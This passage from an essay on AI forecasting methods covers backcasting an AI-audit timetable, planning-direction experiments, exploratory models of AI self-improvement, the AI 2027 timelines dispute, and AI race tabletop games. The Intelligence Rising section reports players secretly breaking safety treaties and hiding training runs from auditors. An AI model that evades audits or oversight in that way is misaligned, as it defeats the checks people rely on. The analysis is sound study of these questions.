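The formula also shows which delays matter. If all the work starts at the end of 2026, the law can take four years instead of two without delaying anything, because the methods and standards together take four years anyway. It can take up to six years before the audits miss their date. The test methods have less room, because taking five years instead of three would use up both spare years.

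The treaty branch is slower. Suppose negotiations take four years, and the three governments then need two years to turn the treaty into domestic law. The legal work would take six years, longer than the methods and standards together, and the total would be 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 years. Treaty talks would have to begin by the end of 2026, while work on three separate laws could wait until the end of 2030. PBL's *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, a report on a workshop co-sponsored by the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes backcasting as a way to identify strategic choices and windows of opportunity. On these figures, the window for starting a treaty closes four years before the window for starting separate laws. A government that would like a treaty but isn't sure of getting one could open talks and fund research on test methods straight away, since it will need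 the methods on either route.

### Experiments on the direction of reasoning

Advocates of backward planning often claim that it makes people think of things they would otherwise miss. The most quoted evidence is *Back to the future*, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. It examined what they called prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as though it had already happened. Their first experiment separately varied whether the event was set in the past or the future and whether it was certain or uncertain. Certainty had a large effect, while the time setting made little difference. People explaining a certain event gave longer explanations, with a higher proportion of reasons that referred to specific events.

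The experiments in this paper compared the length and type of people's explanations, and did not measure whether the reasons were correct. Management writers often cite it for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but the "30 percent" can at most describe how many reasons people gave. The results do support the backcaster's habit of treating the end-state as settled, because people gave more specific explanations when the event was certain.

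Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, tested whether the direction in which people plan a task affects when they expect to finish it. People commonly expect to finish tasks earlier than they do, partly because they base their predictions on a plan in which nothing goes wrong. In four experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to plan backwards from the end of a task, forwards, or without instructions about direction. Each participant then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

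| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined: get ready for a date that evening | 232 students | 31 minutes early | 43 minutes early | 45 minutes early |
| Imagined: write a long paper in two weeks | 136 students | 2.3 days early | 3.4 days early | 3.8 days early |
| Real: a project of their own, due within a month | 147 students | 2.8 days early | 3.9 days early | 4.0 days early |
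| Real: a project of their own, due within two weeks | 187 adults recruited online | 2.6 days early | 4.1 days early | 3.3 days early |

Backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline in all four experiments. They did not expect the task itself to take more hours of work, which suggests that they were allowing for interruptions and other demands on their time. Across the experiments, they also reported more new insights and expected more obstacles, although the effect on obstacles was clear only in the two imagined tasks.

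Only the last experiment tested whether predicting a later finish was more accurate. Two weeks later, 125 of the 187 participants reported that they had finished. Among them, the forward planners had expected to finish 3.9 days early on average and finished 2.0 days early. Those without instructions had expected 3.0 days and finished 1.8 days early. The backward planners had expected 2.8 days and finished 2.6 days early, so on average they were too optimistic by only 0.2 days.

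Wiese and colleagues attribute the improvement to more cautious predictions, but their averages suggest that caution explains at most half of it. Among participants who finished, backward planners had predicted finishing about 0.6 days later than the other two groups, and they actually finished about 0.8 days earlier. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment can't show whether backward planning made people more realistic, more punctual or both. The comparison also leaves out everyone who had not finished or did not reply, whose predictions may well have been the furthest off.

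Planning a law on AI audits is very different from planning a bathroom renovation. The participants planned alone, for tasks lasting hours or weeks, and largely controlled the outcome. Wiese and colleagues suspect that backward planning may help more with distant projects, where people's plans are most simplified, but they did not test this. They also did not test groups, or the version used in the audit timetable, which gives the latest possible start for every step. That version may also lead people to start too late, since backward planners in two of the experiments expected to start significantly later than other participants did. If officials treat "end of 2028" as the planned start for work on test methods, rather than the latest possible one, they will have no spare time to absorb a delay.

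The experiments therefore give some reason to expect that a backward plan will include obstacles a forward plan would miss, but very little reason to trust its durations. A better way to check the durations is to look up how long similar projects took. Wiese and colleagues report that this has reduced delays and cost overruns in large construction projects, but note that it works only where comparable projects exist. An author could look up how long governments have taken to pass safety laws or accredit inspectors in other industries. The test methods have no good comparison, and they are the step the parallel schedule depends on most.

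### What a completed path is evidence for

With enough imagination, an author can find a path to almost any end-state. The opposite of the audit example is a 2035 in which no government requires audits of AI models. Just before that, the last government with such a law must have repealed it. Before that, auditors might have approved several models that later did harm, leading voters to see the auditors as a waste of money. Before that, governments might have hired auditors hastily and given them poor test methods. This path is about as plausible as the one to successful audits, yet the two end-states cannot both come true.

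The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth have described why such paths come so easily. When people try to explain a known outcome, they wrote, the facts that fit a coherent explanation become more prominent, and people tend to forget, play down or reinterpret the rest. They were writing about real events, but a backcaster is in much the same position, because the method requires treating the outcome as given. Writing a backcast can thus make the end-state feel more likely to its author, even if the author learns nothing new about the world.

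Failing to find a path to an end-state should change an estimate of its probability much more than finding one. Suppose the audit end-state seems to have a 20 percent chance before the exercise, and that authors find a path to 95 percent of the end-states that later come true and 90 percent of those that don't. Finding a path then raises the estimate only to about 21 percent. Failing to find one lowers it to about 11 percent, because failure is twice as common for end-states that don't come true.

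Stricter rules make finding a path slightly stronger evidence that the end-state will happen. If each step needs a named actor, a realistic duration and a reason why it is necessary, authors will fail more often. With success rates of 80 and 60 percent instead of 95 and 90, finding a path would raise the estimate from 20 to 25 percent. The estimate could hardly rise much further, because many feasible things never happen. A longer path adds no support either, since each uncertain step is another point where the story can fail.

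Defenders of backcasting can accept all this because, like Robinson, they are concerned with whether the end-state is feasible, and do not offer a path as evidence that it is likely. Kishita and colleagues go further, arguing that backcasting does not overlap with prediction at all, because prediction needs a fairly stable system and backcasting is for systems that have to change.

This is a good reply as far as it goes, and the audit timetable shows that a backcast can identify what must happen by when, even without giving a probability. On the durations given, if nobody has begun work on test methods by the end of 2028, independent audits of every large run in 2035 will be impossible. That holds whether the audits initially had a 2 percent or a 60 percent chance of happening. A sceptic who thinks governments will never agree to audits and an optimist who thinks they will can both check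 whether anyone is funding the research.

The deadline depends on how long each step takes, and in AI this may change along the way. If AI systems helped researchers develop the test methods in one year instead of three, the parallel schedule would shrink from seven years to five, and the latest start would move to the end of 2030. Speeding up the research further would not shorten the schedule any more, because the law would still take two years. But the same progress could produce models that the new methods were not designed to test. To find out which effect is stronger, the author has to simulate how AI develops as the plan proceeds.

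## Building a model and running it forward

A model for this purpose is a set of quantities, such as computing power and research effort, and rules for how they change one another. A computer applies the rules step by step. What people can learn from the result depends largely on whether they can check the model against real-world evidence.

### Prediction and exploration

Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, called models predictive if experiments can validate them and exploratory if they cannot. A model of a beam is predictive because engineers can load a test beam until it breaks and compare the result with their calculations. Most models of wars and economies are exploratory. So is every model of takeoff, because nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence to test the model.

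Running an exploratory model is an experiment on the model itself. It shows what follows from a set of assumptions, which sometimes surprises the people who chose them, but the evidence for those assumptions has to come from elsewhere. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) observes that people often confuse exploratory modeling with prediction. Bankes thought this confusion caused most of the trouble that policy analysts had with computer models.

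Bankes invented a story to illustrate the problem. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff commission a combat simulation that includes everything that might affect a battle. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs set before each run. Operators manage only a few runs, and nobody can explain the results. The project eventually fails because it is too unwieldy, and work on a successor begins immediately. Bankes recommended building several small models instead, each for one question, and adding detail only where a rough version shows that it matters.

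Small models share a weakness with large ones. Modellers tend to describe thoroughly whatever they know how to model and leave out the rest. A model of AI development may therefore include computing power and staff numbers, which are fairly easy to put into equations, but omit something harder to model, such as a president's decision to halt a training run.

An exploratory model can support a firm conclusion even though no version of it is a forecast. A policy that fails in every plausible version of the model is hard to defend, and if a policy works even under assumptions chosen to make it look bad, the case for it is strong. Either conclusion requires an argument about many runs.

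### A toy model of AI improving AI

The first step is to choose a question, because the question determines which variables the model needs. One example is whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI systems took over the research that improves AI software. A very small model can address this with one variable, the software level *A*, which is how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power. It holds computing power constant and leaves out everything else.

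The next step is to write the rule of change. Economists who study innovation often assume that progress depends on research effort and on how much people have already discovered:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k \cdot R^{\lambda} \cdot A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *R* is research effort and *k* sets the overall speed. The parameter λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same machines. The parameter β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth rate by about 29 percent for the same effort.

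With a fixed number of human researchers and β at 0.5, each doubling of the software level would take about 1.4 times as long as the one before. But if AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the rule becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k \cdot A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The time it takes to get from any level *A* to 2*A* follows by integration, as long as λ and β differ:

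$$T(A) = \frac{1 - 2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}}{k(\lambda-\beta)} \cdot A^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$$

Each doubling of the level takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, because the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty, and longer if λ is smaller.

The table shows four runs with β at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months. Ten doublings are about a thousandfold improvement.

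| λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7% longer | 22 months | 167 months | No limit |
| 0.5 | The same | 12 months | 120 months | No limit |
| 0.6 | 7% shorter | 6.4 months | 90 months | 179 months |
| 0.75 | 16% shorter | 2.5 months | 62 months | 75 months |

In the last two rows, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The doubling times form a geometric series, whose sum is the first doubling time divided by one minus the ratio between successive doubling times. For λ at 0.75, that is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.841), or about 75 months. All the doublings after the tenth would take place in the last 13 months.

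Real software cannot become infinitely good, so some constraint would take effect first. Experiments need computing power, training runs take time, and there must be some limit to how much work a given chip can do. The equation includes none of these constraints, so it gives a reason to expect acceleration if λ exceeds β, but no way to predict where the acceleration would stop.

With λ at 0.4, the first three doublings take about 39 months, and with λ at 0.6 they take about 34. The first run slows down indefinitely and the second accelerates without limit, but people living through the first few doublings might not be able to tell which they were in. The quality of AI software is hard to measure precisely, so a five-month gap after three years would be easy to miss.

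### Finding the assumptions that matter

Nobody knows the true values of λ and β, so the modeller sets a range for each. Suppose both can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, and the first doubling can take from 6 to 24 months. The modeller runs the model with 1,000 random combinations of these values and marks the runs in which the doublings get shorter, which should be about 500.

The last step is to find what the marked runs have in common. In this model the answer is obvious from the algebra, but in one with 30 parameters it wouldn't be. Bryant and Lempert proposed a method called *scenario discovery* for such cases in 2010. Bryant had already described the aim of using algorithms to identify the conditions under which a policy might lead to unacceptable outcomes, so that decision-makers could hedge against them, in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*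 (2009). A "scenario" in this sense is a region of the parameter space, which analysts usually describe as a box, such as "λ above 0.55 and β below 0.55".

Two measures show how well a box fits the runs of interest:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{runs of interest inside the box}}{\text{all runs of interest}}$$

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{runs of interest inside the box}}{\text{all runs inside the box}}$$

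Low coverage means that the outcome often happens outside the box, so someone who watches only for the conditions in the box will miss many of the dangerous cases. Low density means that the box contains many false alarms. Here are three ways to describe the 500 accelerating runs:

| Box | Runs inside | Accelerating runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values | 1,000 | 500 | 100% | 50% |
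| λ above 0.55 | 500 | 375 | 75% | 75% |
| λ above 0.55 and β below 0.55 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 100% |

Improving one measure usually worsens the other. Analysts also prefer boxes that restrict few parameters, because people can remember them. None of the boxes restricts the length of the first doubling, which affects when things happen but not whether they accelerate. A researcher studying acceleration should therefore focus on λ and β.

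Analysts commonly find boxes with an algorithm called PRIM, which starts with a box containing every run. According to the documentation for the modelling toolkit TMIP-EMAT, PRIM tries cutting a thin slice off one end of each parameter's range and keeps the cut that most improves the proportion of interesting runs in what remains. It repeats this until a stopping rule applies. The analyst then picks a compromise from the resulting series of boxes. Readers can try this on Bryant and Lempert's data with EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*.

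No box can capture the accelerating runs exactly, because a run accelerates when λ is larger than β, and that boundary is diagonal in the space. An analyst who noticed this could add λ − β as a parameter. The box "λ − β above zero" would then have perfect coverage and density.

The share of runs that accelerate depends on the ranges the modeller chose, so 500 accelerating runs do not amount to a 50 percent chance of acceleration. If the modeller let λ vary from 0.5 to 1.0 instead, about 82 percent of the runs would accelerate, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. Modellers can treat these shares as probabilities only if they believe that the ranges, and the chance of each value within them, describe what is known. People who build the larger models of AI do assume this, so their outputs are forecasts as well as explorations.

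### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson's 2023 model has the same feedback as the toy model, but adds hardware, investment and a gradual handover of work from people to machines. It built on a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, then projected when a developer could afford it. Her median estimate for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's was about 2050.

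Davidson adopted this way of estimating the requirement. The central quantity is *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson divided AI research into many software and hardware tasks and assumed that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. The automated tasks and the computing power available for experiments and for running AI workers determine how much research gets done. That research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute again, though ideas become harder to find along the way.

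How long it takes to go from automating 20 percent of the tasks to automating all of them depends heavily on how much more effective compute full automation requires. As a rough illustration, suppose that a project needs every task done in fixed proportions and that AI does its share almost instantly. When AI does 20 percent of the tasks, the human researchers can concentrate on the other 80 percent and work 1.25 times as fast overall. At 50 percent they work twice as fast, and at 90 percent ten times as fast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and full automation requires ten times as much of it, the transition takes less than a year. If full automation requires 10,000 times as much, the transition takes up to four years, although the speed-up along the way would shorten this.

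With Davidson's parameter settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and software then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues point out that the output depends mostly on the rate and ceiling of automation, which are both highly uncertain. They think the model is useful mainly because it makes people state the assumptions behind any claim about takeoff.

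GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, combines a similar account of AI progress with a model of the wider economy, so users can also see how automation affects output and investment. With its median parameters, it projected AGI in 2034. Both GATE and Davidson's model continue past the point where AI does all AI research, but the AI Futures Project notes that neither model's creators claim it handles that period well.

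Davidson and Epoch AI both anchored their estimates to the brain, which is a weak point. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude depending on what people measure, and modest changes can move Cotra's dates by decades. By 2025, forecasters could instead use METR's measurements of task length.

### The dispute over AI 2027's timelines model

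The AI Futures Project used those measurements in a model that it published alongside AI 2027 in April 2025. The aim was to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that could replace a company's programmers with many faster copies of its best one. The simpler of the model's two versions took METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, and extended it until it reached a length thought sufficient. (The scenario's authors had chosen its dates before this model was finished, and used the model mainly as a check.)

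The result depended on the curve used to extend the time-horizon trend. On an exponential curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time. The model also allowed a superexponential curve, on which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. With the other parameters at their medians, the superhuman coder arrived in September 2028 on the exponential curve and in January 2027 on the superexponential one.

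Critics objected in mid-2025 that the superexponential equation largely determined the answer before any data went in. As in the toy model, if each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the last, all future doublings together take ten times as long as the first, whatever the time horizon is today.

Suppose AI can now handle 15-minute tasks, the next doubling of task length will take five months, and the superhuman coder milestone requires handling tasks of about one working year. That milestone is 13 doublings away. If today's AI were about a thousand times worse and could manage only tasks of just under a second, it would be 23 doublings away.

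| Starting point | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 65 months | 37 months |
| Just under a second | 23 | 115 months | 46 months |

Reducing AI's measured time horizon by a factor of a thousand postpones the date by more than four years on the exponential curve, but by only about eight months on the superexponential curve. The superexponential forecast therefore depends little on the measured time horizon, and no time horizon, however short, could push its date beyond 50 months.

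One reader also complained that the authors had mentioned this infinite growth only in a table, although it had a large effect on the median. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, agreed that the possibility of superexponential growth deserved more prominence. Lifland said the authors had not meant to hide it, pointed to a note in the scenario that also mentioned it, and promised changes to the model.

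The authors kept the superexponential curve, however. They argue that if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends or how sharply. The doubling time could stay the same for another ten years and then shrink, so a forecast for 2027 would need evidence that it is already shrinking.

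By December 2025 the authors had replaced the model, and they reported other faults in the old one. It treated software research as though progress never got harder, so that AI which doubled the pace of research would keep doubling it forever. This is like setting β to zero in the toy model. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Finally, the old model counted only the labour that goes into software research, not the computing power for experiments.

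With median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old superexponential version. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller early boost to research from AI. Slower assumed growth in computing power and staff accounts for about one year, the inclusion of experiments for another, and revised parameter estimates for the last. Only some of the revised estimates reflected new evidence about AI, so most of the five years came from changing the equations. The spread of results from the original model came from varying the parameters, not the equations, so anyone who treated it as the full range of uncertainty would have been badly misled.

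### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, covers the period from the present to superintelligence in three stages. The same equations apply throughout, but different parts of them matter most in each stage.

In the first stage, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, becoming an *Automated Coder*. The December 2025 version estimates how much effective compute this takes by extending METR's trend. It then allows for a slowdown in the growth of computing power and for the help that AI gives researchers in the meantime.

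In the second stage, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but its computing power is still limited, so picking the right ones becomes more valuable. The stage ends with the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which can do all AI research without human help.

In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The speed depends mainly on the same balance that determines the toy model's outcome, between better taste, which gets more progress out of each experiment, and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. The estimate of this balance uses three quantities: how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder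 to find.

The result is a ratio between the lengths of successive doublings of the factor by which AI speeds up software research. The AI 2027 model had a ratio of about 0.7, so each doubling was much shorter than the last. The new model's median is 1.2. If only taste were improving, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the one before, and the explosion would fizzle out. But the uncertainty is wide, and the doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations. Takeoff can still be fast with a ratio above one because the model also lets computing power grow.

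The website lets anyone change the parameters, and the forecasters themselves use different ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, found that replacing the superexponential time-horizon trend with an exponential one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If the time horizon instead doubled every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, the exponential trend gave 2030. The shape of the curve was still one of the most important choices in the model after the dispute.

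The forecasters also adjust the output by hand. In December 2025 Lifland made the model's median for the Automated Coder more than a year later, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Lifland had done the same with the previous model and was glad of it. For takeoff, Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction and raised from 43 to 60 percent the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

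### What changed in 2026

The project revised its forecasts several times during 2026. The table gives each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder, including their adjustments.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

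The April revision came mostly from new data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the latest models had kept to the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. After being impressed by a new model, Kokotajlo also shortened the length of task that an Automated Coder would have to complete reliably, from three years to one. No measurement determines that number, and the project has never had a good way to tell which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does.

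Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder arrives. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extends *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that an uplift of one, meaning no help at all, counts as zero. If the uplift today is *U*, the amount needed is *U\**, and the doubling time is *D*, the wait is

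$$t = D \cdot \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

The date given by the formula depends heavily on the estimate of today's uplift. METR had found an uplift as low as 1.04, in a study that probably understated the effect because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Using that figure would move the date to the spring of 2030. Anthropic's employees had estimated an uplift of 4 in a survey. Using that figure, along with the doubling time of about 3.5 months implied by the survey, would move the date to around May 2027. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, so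 both ends of this range are uncertain.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident, but counting this agreement as three independent confirmations would be a mistake.

Each forecaster chose the parameters for all three methods, and the rest of the model is the same in each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

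The August version also simulates training runs explicitly. A better training method makes no difference until a company has trained a new model with it, and this delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Less than three months later, new evidence contradicted the model. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

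Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

The surprise concerned the effect of AI on research before AI can do all the coding, which the December 2025 revision had reduced more than any other quantity. This shows that correcting real errors in a model can move its output further from the truth, if other errors had been cancelling them out. The AI 2027 model still isn't vindicated, because its higher figures came partly from a bug.

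Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping the model and its parameter ranges but discarding every simulation that did not have a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining simulations, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth between the two months was then slower than in most of the runs that met the November condition.

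Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model's equations are right and only its parameters were off. If the model lacks something important, the surviving runs may match the present only because unusual parameter values compensate for what is missing, and those runs could then mispredict the following year. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. They also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

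Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but disputes this last step. In the AI Futures Model, getting from a superhuman AI researcher to an expert in every field is just another milestone of AI research. People who expect slower progress tend to think that other things slow it down, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. Evidence that AI research is accelerating doesn't show whether they are right. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

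This disagreement is about the model's structure, so changing the parameters can't resolve it. The model converts skill at AI research into general ability very roughly, as its authors say. Someone who thinks AI needs years of real-world data to become good at medicine or diplomacy would have to add a variable for that data and a rule for how fast it accumulates.

### Checking by outsiders

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2026, found no systematic independent replication of Cotra's or Davidson's model, and no systematic attempt to break either one. They list the lack of independent validation among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Climate and macroeconomic models get more of this scrutiny, and Sarma and colleagues think models that influence AI policy and investment deserve as much. They recommend that outside teams challenge the core assumptions, publish how sensitive the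 results are to each one, and compare predictions with outcomes as they become known. They also recommend that these teams be independent of the companies whose futures are being predicted.

AI 2027 published its model's code and parameters, so critics could see how much the superexponential equation mattered. A website with adjustable parameters is less useful for this, because a visitor can change every number without discovering that an equation is wrong. A better test would be for a second team to build its own model from the same evidence, without looking at the first, and see whether the dates agree. Bankes recommended something similar in 1992, arguing that analysts who cannot validate any single model should reason from several.

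Even independent models would probably all leave out whether governments and companies will choose to slow AI development. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies took that advice, the forecasts would no longer apply, and the model does not predict whether they will.

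## Simulating the future with players and step-by-step narrative

A model that includes a government's decision to pause AI development needs a rule for when a president would make it, and nobody knows that rule. The decision might depend on a bargain with a rival country, lobbying, panic after an accident, or someone misreading the evidence. A tabletop exercise, a game in which people play governments, companies or AI systems and decide turn by turn, doesn't need the rule because a person makes the decision. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) recommends games for policy problems in which researchers do not yet know which factors matter or how they are related.

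The organisers still have to decide who is in the game, what each team wants, what it can see and what its actions do. These rules and roles determine how the simulation unfolds, as equations do in a computer model. Suppose three teams play the US, the EU and China negotiating a treaty on AI audits. If a team wins by building AGI first, it has a reason to hide a training run from the auditors. But if the rules provide no way to hide one, the players won't find out whether the treaty could survive cheating.

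### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build advanced AI. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge started it as free-form role play in 2017 and gave it a fixed structure in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play.

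Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. A turn represents two years and goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret.
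3. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen.
4. The facilitator, who acts as referee, decides what happens. This depends on each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and often on dice. The facilitator settles secret actions privately.
5. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, including any problems that new AI products have caused.

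Research progresses through several levels to "radically transformative AI", which in the game means either AGI or a similarly powerful collection of AI services. A team that reaches this level can deploy its system, and a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

Agreements are fragile because teams can break them in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of Microsoft signing a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then continuing in secret. When the teams agree on a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each one whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the teams have put more effort into verification.

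The moderator has a lot of influence over how a game unfolds. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The rest of the game depended on this judgement about Chinese strategy. A moderator who thought the ban would make China more cautious could have said the odds had fallen.

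A tabletop exercise usually ends with a debrief, in which players discuss what they did and why. The organisers of Intelligence Rising also ask facilitators to write an account of each game and rate the prominence of 11 themes, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers.

### What happened in the 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues identify 12 groups of recurring events. Teams nearly always spied on one another and stole AI secrets. Companies urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. American and Chinese companies usually sided with their own governments. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.

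Several of the patterns follow at least partly from the rules:

| Recurring pattern | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments respond to AI's problems too late. | Companies' research keeps creating problems unless governments act in advance. |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the US does. | American attempts face extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress and legal challenges. |
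| Elections disrupt American strategy. | The US holds an election every two turns, and a dice roll helps decide the winner. |
| Teams break AI treaties. | The facilitator may offer each team a private chance to cheat. |

The designers had reasons for these rules, and players may learn a lot from experiencing their effects. But someone who doubts that China could nationalise its companies so easily should not change their mind because it kept happening in the game.

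Other patterns came more from the players. The facilitators presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but their players often sat with each other and planned most of their actions together. No team that could deploy radically transformative AI delayed doing so because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about AI risk, and in at least 10 games more than half worked in AI development or governance.

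This could mean that competition overcomes the caution of even well-informed people, or that people take more risks near the end of a game, when they lose nothing from a bad dice roll. Players did sometimes agree to pause earlier, before anyone had built such a system, and those games often went better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may be less realistic.

The evidence for these patterns is fairly informal. Facilitators filled in the written account for only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, three of them used these accounts as reminders to list what they had learned, then grouped their answers in a session led by a colleague who had not run any of the games. When they write that something happened "often", they are mostly giving an impression.

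In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories. As with the toy model of AI research, this share is not a probability, and an exact count would not make it a forecast, because it depends on how the game is designed. If the designers made chips less important to AI progress, players would have less reason to invade.

The choice of players also affects the results. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, 7 in the US, 8 entirely online and none in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese government in the games usually behaved more consistently than the American one and took safety at least as seriously. They acknowledge that players, who were mostly from Europe and the US, felt less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. The finding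 about China is therefore mainly evidence of how Europeans and Americans interested in AI imagine the Chinese government.

The facilitators nevertheless write that running the games made them more willing to accept China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western countries. They acknowledge a risk of bias, because the same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and regularly compared notes while doing so. They would like other teams to develop their own games so that people can compare the results.

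They also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, partly to convince players that such speed was possible. By 2024 they thought the faster pace had proved surprisingly accurate. They were less happy with the choice of companies, because the game focused on large firms while start-ups were producing many of the best AI systems.

### Starting in the middle of the race

An exercise can also begin partway through a scenario. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, which the organisation has run more than 30 times with AI researchers, congressional staff, journalists and others. The game starts in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

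The organisers chose this moment because it is the last one in their story they feel they can predict with much confidence. They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before AI can automate research engineering, but will consider extreme measures soon afterwards. This divides the work reasonably between models and players, but it means no player can find out what would have happened if a government had acted in 2026.

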